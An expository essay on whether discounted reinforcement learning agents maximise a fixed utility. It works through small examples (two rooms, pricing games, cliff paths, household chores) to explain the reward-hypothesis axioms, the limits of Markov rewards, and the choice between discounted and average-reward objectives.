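# Whether discounted reinforcement learning maximises a fixed objective, and what learned strategies show about rational choice

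## Policies, rewards, discounting and what it means to maximise a utility

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called a reward after each action, and gradually shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. Engineers have trained game players, robot controllers, pricing software and language models this way. Most of the methods give later rewards less weight than earlier ones, which is called discounting.

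People often describe a trained program in the language of rational choice, as an agent whose goal is to maximise its discounted reward. The reward hypothesis is the optimistic version of this idea. It holds that maximising the expected sum of a single reward signal captures everything people mean by goals and purposes. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts it among the assumptions that researchers accept too easily. Whether a trained program maximises one fixed utility function is partly a mathematical question and partly an experimental one, but answering it first requires defining the terms.

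### A problem with two rooms

A robot works in two rooms, A and B, and its state is the room it is in. At each step, its action is to choose which room to be in next. The reward is 1 for staying in A, 2 for staying in B, −1 for moving from A to B, and 0 for moving from B to A. The layout comes from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), a paper on rewards that fail to match what their designers intended, but the rewards here are invented for illustration. They are Markov rewards because each depends only on the current state and action.

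A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each state. The robot has four policies without randomness: always choose A, always choose B, stay put wherever it is, or swap rooms at every step. The return is the sum of rewards along a course of events. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the first reward counts in full, the second is multiplied by γ, the third by γ², and so on. With γ = 0.5, staying in A forever gives 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Staying in B forever has a return of 4, so moving there from A and staying gives −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. A value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy.

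| Policy | From A, γ = 0.5 | From B, γ = 0.5 | From A, γ = 0.9 | From B, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 2 | 1 | 10 | 9 |
| Stay put | 2 | 4 | 10 | 20 |
| Always B | 1 | 4 | 17 | 20 |
| Swap | −1.33 | −0.67 | −5.26 | −4.74 |

With the same rooms and rewards, the best policy is to stay put at γ = 0.5 but to move to B and remain there at γ = 0.9, because the higher reward in B then outweighs the loss from moving. The best policy changes at γ = 2/3.

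Zhao (2025), in *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, follows the usual convention and ranks one policy at least as high as another only if its value is at least as high in every state. This leaves some pairs unranked. At γ = 0.5, "always A" has a higher value than "always B" from room A (2 against 1) but a lower one from room B (1 against 4). Comparing any two policies requires an objective function, which gives each policy a single number. The obvious way to get one is to average a policy's values over the starting states, weighted by how likely each state is. If the robot is equally likely to start in either room, "always B" wins by 2.5 to 1.5, but if it always starts in A, "always A" wins by 2 to 1. Even without these weights, a problem with finitely many states and actions always has some policy that no other policy beats from any state, and at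 least one such policy involves no randomness.

Training has to find a good policy without being given the table. Q-learning estimates, for every pair of state and action, the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step it moves the estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the new state. Once the robot has learned that staying in B is worth 4 at γ = 0.5, each trip from A to B moves the estimate for that move towards −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1, while the estimate for staying in A settles at 2. Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly. The policy acts with some randomness, and training raises the probability of actions that preceded better returns than usual. Many systems combine the two methods, with one component choosing actions and another estimating how good they are.

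### When other agents are part of the problem

Now let two shops each charge a high or a low price. Each cell gives the profit of the row's shop first.

| | Other shop: high | Other shop: low |
|---|---|---|
| **High** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Low** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A best response is a strategy that earns as much as possible against what the other players do. Here a low price is the best response to a high one (5 beats 3) and also to a low one (1 beats 0). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the others. If the shops meet only once, the only equilibrium is for both to charge the low price. They would both earn more if both charged the high price, but either could then gain by undercutting the other.

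Repetition changes this. Suppose each shop follows the rule "charge high until someone has charged low, then charge low forever". Against that rule, charging high at every step earns 3/(1−γ), while undercutting earns 5 once and 1 per step from then on. With γ = 0.9, charging high earns 30 and undercutting earns 14, so the high prices hold. With γ = 0.3, undercutting earns more, about 5.4 against 4.3, so they do not. The break-even point is γ = 0.5. The discount factor therefore determines which behaviour is an equilibrium. When the high prices hold, neither shop ever charges the low price, so play never reaches the states that follow an undercut. The high prices still depend on what the two policies would do in these off-path states.

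### What the discount factor stands for

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026), a paper on training risk-sensitive agents, gives three reasons for using the discount factor γ: it encodes a preference about time, it models uncertainty about when the task will end, and it makes learning more stable. These reasons are easy to confuse because the formula is the same in all three cases.

Economists mostly treat discounting as a preference. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces this view to Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1960 derived a single constant discount factor from two assumptions: the agent prefers earlier rewards to otherwise equal later ones, and its preferences depend on relative delays rather than calendar dates. On this view, γ describes the agent. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) point out in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement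 learning* that γ can be translated into an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step. A γ of 0.9 corresponds to about 11 per cent per step, and a γ of 0.5, which would make the agent very impatient, corresponds to 100 per cent.

The discount factor γ can also describe the world rather than the robot's preferences. Suppose the robot values all rewards equally, but after every step there is a chance of 1−γ that someone switches it off for good. With γ = 0.5 it acts for two steps on average, so staying in A brings an expected total of 2, the same as the discounted figure. Dewanto and Gallagher explain that the expected undiscounted total equals the discounted return for every policy, provided the chance of ending is the same at every step. If moving between rooms were riskier than staying, a single γ could not represent the risk correctly. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*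 (2019) extends this interpretation to other discount curves, each of which corresponds to some pattern of hazard, so training under a curve prepares a policy for the matching hazard.

γ is also an engineering setting. Setting it below 1 keeps the sum of rewards finite when the task has no end. It also makes value estimates converge, because each full update shrinks the largest gap between two candidate value functions to at most γ times its previous size. At γ = 0.5, a gap of 8 falls to at most 4, then 2, then 1; at γ = 0.99, halving the gap can take about 69 updates. A lower γ also reduces the noise in policy-gradient estimates, but it biases them because distant rewards barely count. Dewanto and Gallagher call such discounting artificial when nothing in the task calls for it. It is still common, and Zhao observes that systems built on neural networks generally perform more stably with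 a lower γ, even when the intended objective includes no discounting.

A discount factor chosen to stabilise training also changes which behaviour counts as good. Zhao gives the example of an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a destination. Without discounting, the agent gains nothing by arriving sooner. With γ = 0.9, a delay of five steps cuts the reward's weight to 0.59 and a delay of twenty cuts it to 0.12, so the agent now does better by arriving quickly, though nobody wrote speed into the reward. In the two rooms, an engineer who cares about long-run reward per step (the average-reward objective) would want the robot in B, but setting γ to 0.5 to stabilise training produces a robot that stays in A. This behaviour results from a choice made for convenience in training, so an observer would be wrong to infer from it a preference for earlier rewards.

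### Why any policy maximises something

A utility function here assigns a number to every possible course of events, and maximising utility means maximising the expected value of that number. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, notes that multiplying the function by a positive constant or adding a constant does not change the choices it implies. The discounted return is one such function, and there are many stranger ones.

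Any policy looks like a maximiser if utility is defined as 1 whenever the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. Grace (2021) restates this argument in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, attributing it to the AI researcher Rohin Shah and others before him. In her example, a creature only twitches on the ground, and some utility function ranks exactly that series of twitches above everything else.

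*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves a version for ordinary rewards: give 0 for every action the policy sometimes takes in a state and −1 for every action it never takes there. The policy's return is 0 and no return can be higher. If the policy involves no randomness, it is the only optimal one. In the two rooms, "swap" came last by a wide margin at both discount factors. Pay 0 for moving and −1 for staying, and "swap" earns 0 while each of the other three earns −1 or −2 at γ = 0.5, depending on where it starts. (Using 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0 closes a small loophole. Where some actions end the task, an agent paid 1 per correct step might do better by making one wrong move that keeps the task going.)

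So the bare statement "this policy maximises some utility" is true of every policy, even a broken robot's, and we learn nothing about a policy from hearing it.

### What gives the claim content

The utility in this construction is chosen to fit the finished behaviour, and the replies to it all restrict that choice in some way. One reply is to require a simple utility. The constructed reward only restates the policy, with an entry for every situation, whereas "reach the cheese" covers any number of mazes in three words. Simplicity helps little in a tiny problem, though. For the two rooms, even the original rewards take four numbers to specify, which is more than the two choices in the policy they are meant to explain.

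Fixing the utility before looking at the behaviour is a cleaner restriction. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) uses it to measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed at a given goal. The paper starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we may ascribe goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict it. In its example, a mouse stands in the middle of a grid, and cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The score is how much better we predict the mouse's move by assuming that it is after the cheese, with whatever degree of competence fits best, than by giving each direction equal probability. The improvement is measured as the gain in the average log probability of the mouse's actual move. A mouse that heads for the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19, one that always does so scores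 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

The measure has the old problem if the utility is chosen after the behaviour is observed. Suppose a mouse always goes left. The hypothesis that it is pursuing cheese predicts its moves no better than a coin flip, so it scores 0, but under a utility that rewards going left, the same mouse gets the maximum score of 0.69. Oddly, as MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge, a mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores as high as one that always finds it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) gives altered versions of the example in which random wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and concludes that behavioural definitions of this kind are too permissive unless qualified.

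The most demanding test is prediction in new situations. Suppose the robot stays put in both rooms. That behaviour fits both the original rewards with γ = 0.5 and a reward for never moving. Now raise the reward for staying in B from 2 to 4. If the robot maximises the original rewards, with this change, moving from A is worth −1 + 0.5 × 8 = 3, which is more than the 2 it gets by staying in A, so it should move. If it maximises a reward for never moving, it should stay. This test works only if the robot trains again after the change, or if its state included the reward rate all along. A frozen policy (one examined with learning switched off) whose only input is the current room cannot react to the new reward. Even a perfect maximiser is hard to predict when the observer does not know its model of the world. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) derives the condition for ruling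 out a decision in a changed setting: some alternative must be better under every model of the world still in contention, and by a set margin if the agent maximises only approximately.

Grace herself replies that an agent can look coherent from outside without being coherent given the preferences it actually has. She imagines an assistant program that buys a gym membership at $5 a week, upgrades to $7 for added morning classes, then takes $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. Someone could want exactly that sequence. But if the program simply prefers better memberships and more money, it has paid an extra dollar for nothing, and the program, its makers and its users all have an incentive to remove the inconsistency. This seems right, but it requires something inside the program, apart from its behaviour, that counts as a preference, which Grace concedes is not obvious. She also leaves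 open how strong the incentive is.

### The questions an examination has to keep apart

It is trivial to find a reward that makes a given policy the best, but harder to find one that reproduces a whole ranking of policies. In the two-room layout with γ = 0.5 and equal chances of starting in either room, the policValues V always satisfy 2V(always A) + 2V(always B) = 3V(stay put) + V(swap), whatever the rewards. No reward can therefore rank "stay put" and "swap" both above the other two. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* counts the strict rankings that put "always B" above "always A" and finds that rewards can produce only 6 of the 12. The other six are also valid preferences, but no Markov reward with this discount factor can express them.

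Training may not maximise an objective even when one is defined, because the updates can follow something else or stall. Suppose the robot starts in A with all its estimates at zero, tries staying first and never explores. It collects 1 per step and its estimate for staying rises, so it keeps staying and never finds out that at γ = 0.9 moving is worth 17 and staying only 10. Abel and colleagues quote a similar remark from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook, that trying to maximise a quantity does not mean the quantity is ever maximised.

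A trained policy that maximises the function from its starting state may not maximise it from states it never reaches. Suppose the robot always begins in A and γ is 0.5. "Always A" and "stay put" both earn 2, the most possible, and training on the return from A doesn't distinguish them because neither ever visits B. But if the robot is placed in B, "always A" earns 1 and "stay put" earns 4. Whether the policy also maximises the function from later moments is a separate question of time consistency, meaning whether a plan preferred now is still preferred when the time comes to carry it out. *Math for AI safety* treats it as an assumption that an agent trained on a reward adopts that reward as its own utility, and says that a theory predicting an agent's effective utility from its training would be an important advance.

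## Checking whether preferences can be written as a discounted sum of rewards

Some rankings of the two-room policies cannot be expressed with a Markov reward. This counts against the reward hypothesis, the idea that any goal can be written as a reward to maximise.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out what conditions a goal must meet for the reward hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences between lotteries over histories. A history is a finite record of what the agent observed and did, and a lottery gives each of several histories a probability. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the lottery it produces is always preferred. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) point out that this rule is only one natural way to derive preferences about policies from preferences about outcomes,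 so the result depends on accepting it.

### Four axioms about chance

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1940s work on utility. Bowling and colleagues illustrate them with examples about food.

- Completeness: the agent prefers one of any two lotteries or is indifferent. Liking apples and bananas equally is fine, but having no view on how they compare is not.
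- Transitivity: an agent that prefers apples to bananas and bananas to chocolate also prefers apples to chocolate.
- Independence: an agent that prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to a coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.
- Continuity: if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, some gamble between the apple and the chocolate is exactly as good as a sure banana.

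*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) uses break-even gambles to turn preferences into numbers. The best outcome gets 1, the worst gets 0, and every other outcome gets its break-even probability. For example, suppose the apple is the best outcome and chocolate the worst. If a 70 per cent chance of the apple, and otherwise chocolate, is as good as a sure banana, the banana gets 0.7. The utility of a lottery is then the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

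A Markov reward needs a fifth axiom in addition to these four. With the four alone, we can define the reward for each step as the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but the reward for one action in one state can depend on everything that came before. Bowling and colleagues note that an agent with limited memory may be unable to compute such a reward.

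### The axiom about time

Suppose an agent compares two futures, A and B, then compares them again with the same step t added before each. The fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, requires the second preference to be γ(t) times as strong as the first, where γ(t) lies between 0 and 1 and depends on t but not on A or B.

Lotteries can express "strength of preference" without any numbers for utility. If γ(t) is 0.5, the agent must be indifferent between these two:

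- a 2/3 chance of t followed by A, and a 1/3 chance of B alone;
- a 2/3 chance of t followed by B, and a 1/3 chance of A alone.

In general the two probabilities are 1/(1+γ(t)) and γ(t)/(1+γ(t)). The proof that the five axioms yield a reward and a discount factor is short:

1. The first four axioms give a utility function u. Shift it so that the empty history, in which nothing has happened, has utility 0.
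2. Define the reward r(t) as the utility of the history that consists of step t alone.
3. Apply the fifth axiom with any history h as A and the empty history as B. Multiplying both sides by 1+γ(t) leaves u(t then h) + γ(t) × 0 = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).
4. So u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). If γ is the same for every step, the sum is the ordinary discounted return. Conversely, every goal of this form satisfies all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have published a computer-checked version of the proof.

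They also give an algorithm that recovers the reward and the discount from comparisons. It finds γ(t) by comparing the utility of taking a step once with the utility of taking it twice in a row: γ(t) = u(t then t)/u(t) − 1. In the two rooms with γ = 0.5, staying in A is worth 1 once and 1.5 twice, so the formula correctly gives 0.5. But for the move from A to B, the formula requires the utility of moving from A to B twice in a row, which is impossible. The theorem defines goals without reference to any environment, so it assumes preferences over impossible histories too.

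### When the discount factor varies

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, objects to asking for such preferences. He argues that it makes no sense for a chess program to evaluate a game in which the same pawn makes the same opening move three times. His own axioms concern pairs of a starting state and a policy. Besides four standard axioms about lotteries, he assumes that actions the agent never gets to take do not matter, that preferences between plans agree before and after a step, and that the effect of switching policy approaches zero as the switch moves further into the future. From these he derives a reward and a multiplier for each state-action pair. The multiplier replaces γ, but it can vary and may exceed 1.

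His main example is a walker who follows a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path and can drop one level at a time but never climb. Staying low forever is worth 100, staying high 50 and staying in the middle 0. From the middle path, dropping at once is worth 80, and waiting one step before dropping is worth 70. From the high path, dropping to the low path in two consecutive steps is worth 70 if the walker starts at once and 60 if the walker waits one step first.

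Nothing here looks irrational, yet no fixed discount factor fits. With γ = 0.9, waiting one step in the middle requires 70 = r + 0.9 × 80, so r is −2 and staying there forever comes to −20. Waiting on the high path requires 60 = r + 0.9 × 70, so r is −3 and staying forever comes to −30. The middle path now outranks the high one, the reverse of the original preference, and the same reversal occurs for every fixed γ below 1. A varying discount reproduces all the original figures:

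| Move | Varying discount: reward | Varying discount: multiplier | Fixed γ = 0.9: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay low | 10 | 0.9 | 10 |
| Middle to low | −10 | 0.9 | −10 |
| Stay in the middle | 0 | 0.875 | −2 |
| High to middle | −2 | 0.9 | −2 |
| Stay high | 25 | 0.5 | −3 |

Pitis changes the example to allow a multiplier above 1. A walker who tries to stay high now trips half the time and slides to the middle, and the multiplier for staying high rises to 1.2. A walker who keeps trying, and heads for the low path after tripping, has utility U = 25 + 1.2 × (0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The total is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, while the compounded multiplier grows by only a fifth. Earlier economists had capped the multiplier at 1 by requiring bounded utility for every imaginable sequence, including endless repetitions of a single step.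 Pitis again replies that impossible sequences need no utility.

Still, Pitis proves that for any fixed discount γ with 0 ≤ γ < 1, exactly one reward function reproduces both the best policy and its values. The reward for an action is the utility of taking it and then acting as well as possible, minus γ times the expected best utility from the next state. On the cliff with γ = 0.9, this gives the fixed-discount column on the right of the table, under which the walker correctly drops to the low path at once. We therefore cannot tell from the best behaviour whether the underlying preferences have a constant discount. The reward makes mistakes only in ranking worse policies, but Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, argue that these rankings matter. Training in a complex environment often cannot find the best policy, they say, so a reward has to rank correctly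 the imperfect ones that training might produce.

### A task that no Markov reward expresses

Some goals cannot be written as a discounted sum of rewards even if the discount varies. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) describes a task with two states and two actions, in which the acceptable policies are the two that choose a different action in each state. For example, suppose a household robot works one shift each morning and one each evening, and can either sweep or polish in each shift. Its owner wants both jobs done every day, in either order. The state is just whether it is morning or evening.

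Any Markov reward here consists of four numbers, one for each job at each time. Over a day, "sweep then polish" gets the morning reward for sweeping plus γ times the evening reward for polishing, and the other three policies are scored the same way. The two acceptable policies have the same combined total as "sweep twice" and "polish twice", because each pair includes each of the four rewards once. The acceptable policies therefore cannot both beat both unacceptable ones. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the only nonzero rewards are 1 for morning sweeping and 1 for evening polishing, "sweep then polish" gets 1.9 a day, but the equally acceptable "polish then sweep" gets 0, less than either unacceptable policy.

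The goal breaks the fifth axiom, which allows a step placed before two futures to weaken a preference between them but not to reverse it. The owner prefers an evening of polishing after a morning of sweeping and an evening of sweeping after a morning of polishing, so the preference between the two evenings reverses with the morning's task.

Abel and colleagues' procedure determines whether a reward exists for a given set of acceptable policies. It calculates how often, with discounting, each acceptable policy visits each pair of state and action, and does the same for every unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state. A policy's return is the sum of these visit counts, each multiplied by the unknown reward for that pair. The procedure then searches for rewards that give all acceptable policies the same return, with the widest possible gap between that return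 and the highest return among the others. If the widest gap is above zero, the procedure outputs the rewards; otherwise, it reports that none exist. For the household robot, the widest gap is zero, so no suitable reward exists. The running time grows polynomially with the size of the problem if rewards may take any value. Restricting them to a finite list makes the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently.

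Inexpressible tasks also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many settings, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, no reward could express some of the sets, and the share of inexpressible sets rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of several environments even when no single reward expresses it in all of them.

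### Reasonable goals that break the axioms

The household robot's goal is ordinary, and goals that break the other axioms are not hard to find either. Values that cannot be compared break completeness. In *Three Dogmas*, Abel and colleagues mention happiness and justice, which some philosophers think have no common measure. A designer who writes a single reward for both still sets how much of one makes up for a loss of the other.

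Strict priorities violate continuity. If a taxi company puts safety absolutely before speed, no chance of a crash is small enough to be worth a faster trip, so there is no break-even gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that a goal defined over several rewards can be expressed as one Markov reward only if it amounts to a weighted sum of them. Apart from degenerate cases, this rules out ranking the rewards by strict priority, judging a policy by its lowest-scoring reward, and counting how many rewards reach a threshold.

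Bowling and colleagues show that limits on average risk can make preferences violate independence. Suppose the company wants the highest earnings with average damage of at most 1. A cautious plan earns 5 with no damage, and a bold plan earns 10 with damage of 2, so the company must prefer the cautious plan. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi goes out. The bold plan then averages earnings of 5 and damage of 1, which is allowed, while the cautious plan averages earnings of only 2.5. The company now prefers the bold plan, even though the coin affects both plans equally.

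Risk aversion is a milder problem. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing. An agent that maximises the expected square root of its total reward has this preference (2.24 against 1.66) and satisfies all four axioms about chance. But if it has already earned 100, it prefers the gamble (10.27 against 10.25). This violates the fifth axiom, which forbids past earnings from reversing a choice about future rewards.

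### What a richer state restores, and its cost

The usual reply is that the state left out information the goal depends on. If the household robot's state includes which job it did that morning, a reward of 1 for doing the other job in the evening is Markov and expresses the goal. For the risk-averse agent, the missing information is its total reward so far. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, call such a running total the stock. After each step they add the new reward and divide by γ, which keeps past rewards on the same scale as future ones. A policy that depends only on the current state and stock can then be optimal for many risk-sensitive goals. In the video game Pong, they trained a single agent to finish with any score they specified within a range.

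This reply works only for the fifth axiom. Even if the state includes the entire history, which is the most it can include, a reward that ranks all policies correctly exists only if the preferences satisfy the other four axioms. More memory would not help the taxi company with its limit on average damage. The bold plan became acceptable because the taxi might have stayed in the garage, and a record of the trip it made does not contain that fact. More memory would help if the company instead applied a fixed penalty for exceeding a damage limit within a single run, because the state could then include a running total of the damage. Skalse and Abate find a similar difficulty with instructions such as "always be able to return to the start", which concern what the agent could have done as well as what it did.

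When adding memory to the state does work, it makes learning harder. If the household robot remembers its morning job, it has three states instead of two and eight deterministic policies instead of four. Remembering every choice between two actions over 20 steps gives more than a million possible histories. A reward machine keeps the memory small by tracking progress through a fixed number of stages. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), a miner is paid for reaching a market, and the amount depends on whether the miner collected gold or platinum earlier. The fixed number of stages also limits which tasks a reward machine suits, and according to *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025), standard reward machines are unsuitable for tasks that require counting. Combining goals with different discount factors also requires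 memory, as the title of *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) indicates.

Replacing Markov rewards with another way of specifying goals still involves a trade-off between what can be expressed and how easily it can be optimised. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared 17 options in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. They found none that could express everything the others could and was also straightforward to optimise with current techniques.

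Adding memory also weakens the original claim. If the state can grow without limit, the fifth axiom excludes nothing, and "this goal has a Markov reward" means only that the goal satisfies the four axioms about chance. That claim has more content than one based on a utility function fitted to behaviour after the fact, but it has little to do with discounting. Anyone who claims that a policy maximises a discounted reward therefore has to specify what the state contains, preferably before observing the policy's behaviour.

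## Choosing the objective for a task that never ends

Even when a goal can be written as a discounted sum of rewards, ranking all the policies still requires an objective function. For tasks that divide into episodes, such as games of chess, this can be the expected total reward per episode. Continuing tasks, such as routing internet packets, managing warehouse stock or cooling a data centre, have no such divisions. Naik, Shariff and colleagues (2019) argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* that discounting gives these tasks no proper objective, and they recommend maximising average reward instead.

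### When no available policy is best

In the two rooms with γ = 0.5, comparing values state by state left "always A" and "always B" unranked. This did no harm because "stay put" was at least as good as both from either room. But if the robot's sensor fails and it can no longer tell which room it is in, it cannot carry out "stay put", and the only policies without randomness that remain are "always A" and "always B", which are unranked.

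Naik and colleagues think large-scale reinforcement learning is usually in this position. Function approximation represents a policy with fewer parameters than there are states, so most policies are unavailable, usually including the optimal one. The agent should then find the best policy it can represent. But comparing policies state by state gives only a partial order, in which some policies can't be ranked against each other, so there may be no best one.

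The same thing happens when the agent has no influence over the state. Suppose a machine is in state 1 with probability 0.7 at each step and in state 2 otherwise, and the agent cannot tell which state it is in. Action x gives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 2, while action y does the reverse. An agent that always chooses x receives an average reward of 0.7 per step. With γ = 0.5, the rewards after the first step are worth 0.5 × 0.7/(1 − 0.5) = 0.7. Adding the first reward gives a value of 1.7 from state 1 and 0.7 from state 2. Always choosing y gives 0.3 from state 1 and 1.3 from state 2, so neither policy is better in both states.

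Randomising doesn't help. If the agent chooses x with probability p, its value is 0.3 + 1.4p from state 1 and 1.3 − 0.6p from state 2. Raising p increases the first value and lowers the second, so no two of these policies can be ranked. Yet x looks like the obvious choice for an agent that will pass through both states forever, since x earns 0.7 per step and y earns 0.3.

### Weighting states by how often the policy visits them

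An objective that averages a policy's values over the states depends on the weights. Naik and colleagues reject weights based on where the agent starts, because it may never return there and the early part of an endless life deserves no special treatment. Any other fixed weights are extra information that a designer must supply on top of the reward. The natural weights, in their view, are the shares of time that the policy itself spends in each state. With those weights, the discount factor stops mattering:

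weighted average of discounted values = average reward / (1 − γ)

This is because, if the starting state is drawn according to those shares, the state after every step has the same distribution. The expected reward at every step therefore equals the average reward, r, and the discounted sum is r + γr + γ²r + … = r/(1 − γ). For the policy that always chooses x, the weighted average is 0.7 × 1.7 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.4, which matches the formula's 0.7/0.5. For y it is 0.6. Changing γ multiplies both scores by the same factor, so x scores higher at every γ.

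*Unifying task specification in reinforcement learning* (2016) gives the derivation in matrix form and points out that it fails when the discount varies between transitions, as the discount did for Pitis's walker on the cliff. Naik and colleagues note that the derivation also fails for hyperbolic discounting, because the weights add up to infinity.

Average reward can also depend on where the robot starts. In the two-room example, a robot that stays put earns 1 per step if it starts in A and 2 per step if it starts in B, so the same policy has two average rewards. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual solution, which is to assume that a policy ends up circulating among the same set of states wherever it starts. Without that assumption, someone has to choose weights for the starting states even under average reward.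 Naik and colleagues object to this same choice in discounting, so their preferred objective fully avoids it only in some environments.

### Why a greedy agent still depends on γ

Despite the identity, an algorithm that uses a discount factor can, for some values of that factor, fail to maximise average reward. Naik and colleagues show this with a problem that contains a single choice. From one state, going left brings a reward of 1 immediately, and going right brings a reward of 2 later. Either way, the agent then returns to the choice. Suppose each loop takes five steps, with the reward of 1 arriving on the first step of the left loop and the reward of 2 on the last step of the right loop.

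Going right earns 2/5 = 0.4 per step and going left earns 0.2, so right has the higher average reward whatever γ is. But discounted to the moment of choice, each loop to the right is worth 2γ⁴ and each loop to the left is worth 1. The two are equal when γ⁴ = 1/2, or γ ≈ 0.841. For smaller γ, an agent that picks the action with the higher discounted value goes left forever.

With γ = 0.5, the discounted values around the two loops are:

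| Steps since the choice | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the choice) | 1.03 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 2.06 |
| **Average** | **0.40** | **0.80** |

The averages agree with the identity, which gives 0.2/0.5 for left and 0.4/0.5 for right. Going right has the higher average because the agent spends most of its time closer to the larger reward. A greedy algorithm such as Q-learning compares only the values in the first row, where left is much higher. It ignores how the choice changes the states the agent will occupy later. Changing γ changes the problem that such an algorithm solves.

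### How close to 1 is close enough

Raising γ far enough fixes the two-loop problem and any other problem with finitely many states and actions. Dewanto and Gallagher explain why using an expansion from the mathematician David Blackwell. Near γ = 1, a policy's value is its average reward divided by 1 − γ, plus a constant, plus a remainder that shrinks to zero. In the two rooms, "always B" from room A is worth exactly 2/(1 − γ) − 3, and "always A" is worth 1/(1 − γ). The 3 is the one-off loss from moving. The gap between the first terms is 1/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and exceeds that loss once γ passes 2/3.

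A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and the value of each is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor γ. As γ varies, the values of any two policies either coincide or cross a finite number of times. Beyond the last crossing, the same policies stay optimal for every γ below 1. These Blackwell-optimal policies also maximise average reward.

This weakens the argument that there may be no best available policy. In the example with the lookalike states, x is better than y even from state 2 once γ exceeds 5/7, or about 0.71. At γ = 0.9, x is worth 6.3 from state 2 and y only 3.7, so x is best from both states. The example had no best policy because it combined a restricted set of policies with a low discount factor.

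However, the threshold can be very close to 1. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) construct a problem that works like a ladder. At the bottom, the agent can rest for a reward of 0 or attempt a climb for a reward of −1. With 20 states and fair coins, it reaches the top only by winning 19 tosses in a row, and any loss sends it back to the bottom. At the top, it receives a reward of 1 per step forever. An agent that keeps trying will eventually reach the top and average 1 per step, so under average reward it should climb. But only about one attempt in 524,000 succeeds, so a discounting agent will rest unless γ is above roughly 0.999998.

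Allamigeon and colleagues also give a formula for a discount factor that is certain to be high enough. For the two rooms it gives 0.96, well above the true threshold of 2/3. The formula uses the number of states, the size of the rewards and a common denominator for all the transition probabilities. An agent still learning how its environment works does not have these.

Setting γ extremely high to be safe makes training harder. With γ = 0.999, the policy "always B" is worth 2,000 from room B and 1,997 from room A. A neural network has to get this small difference right while also fitting the large part that both values share. Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested four standard algorithms on 15 simulated-robot tasks and scored the trained policies by reward per step. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 lowered the score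 in 53 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task, though some of the drops were tiny. On one version of a task where a humanoid robot has to move forward, the algorithms lost 42 to 75 per cent of their advantage over random behaviour. On a swimming task, however, two of the algorithms increased their advantage about eightfold.

Wan and colleagues also added 100 to every reward. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change how policies rank, but almost every algorithm did far worse. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward from each reward removes much of this shared amount. With this correction, the algorithms handled the added 100 well, and a high γ still hurt them, but much less.

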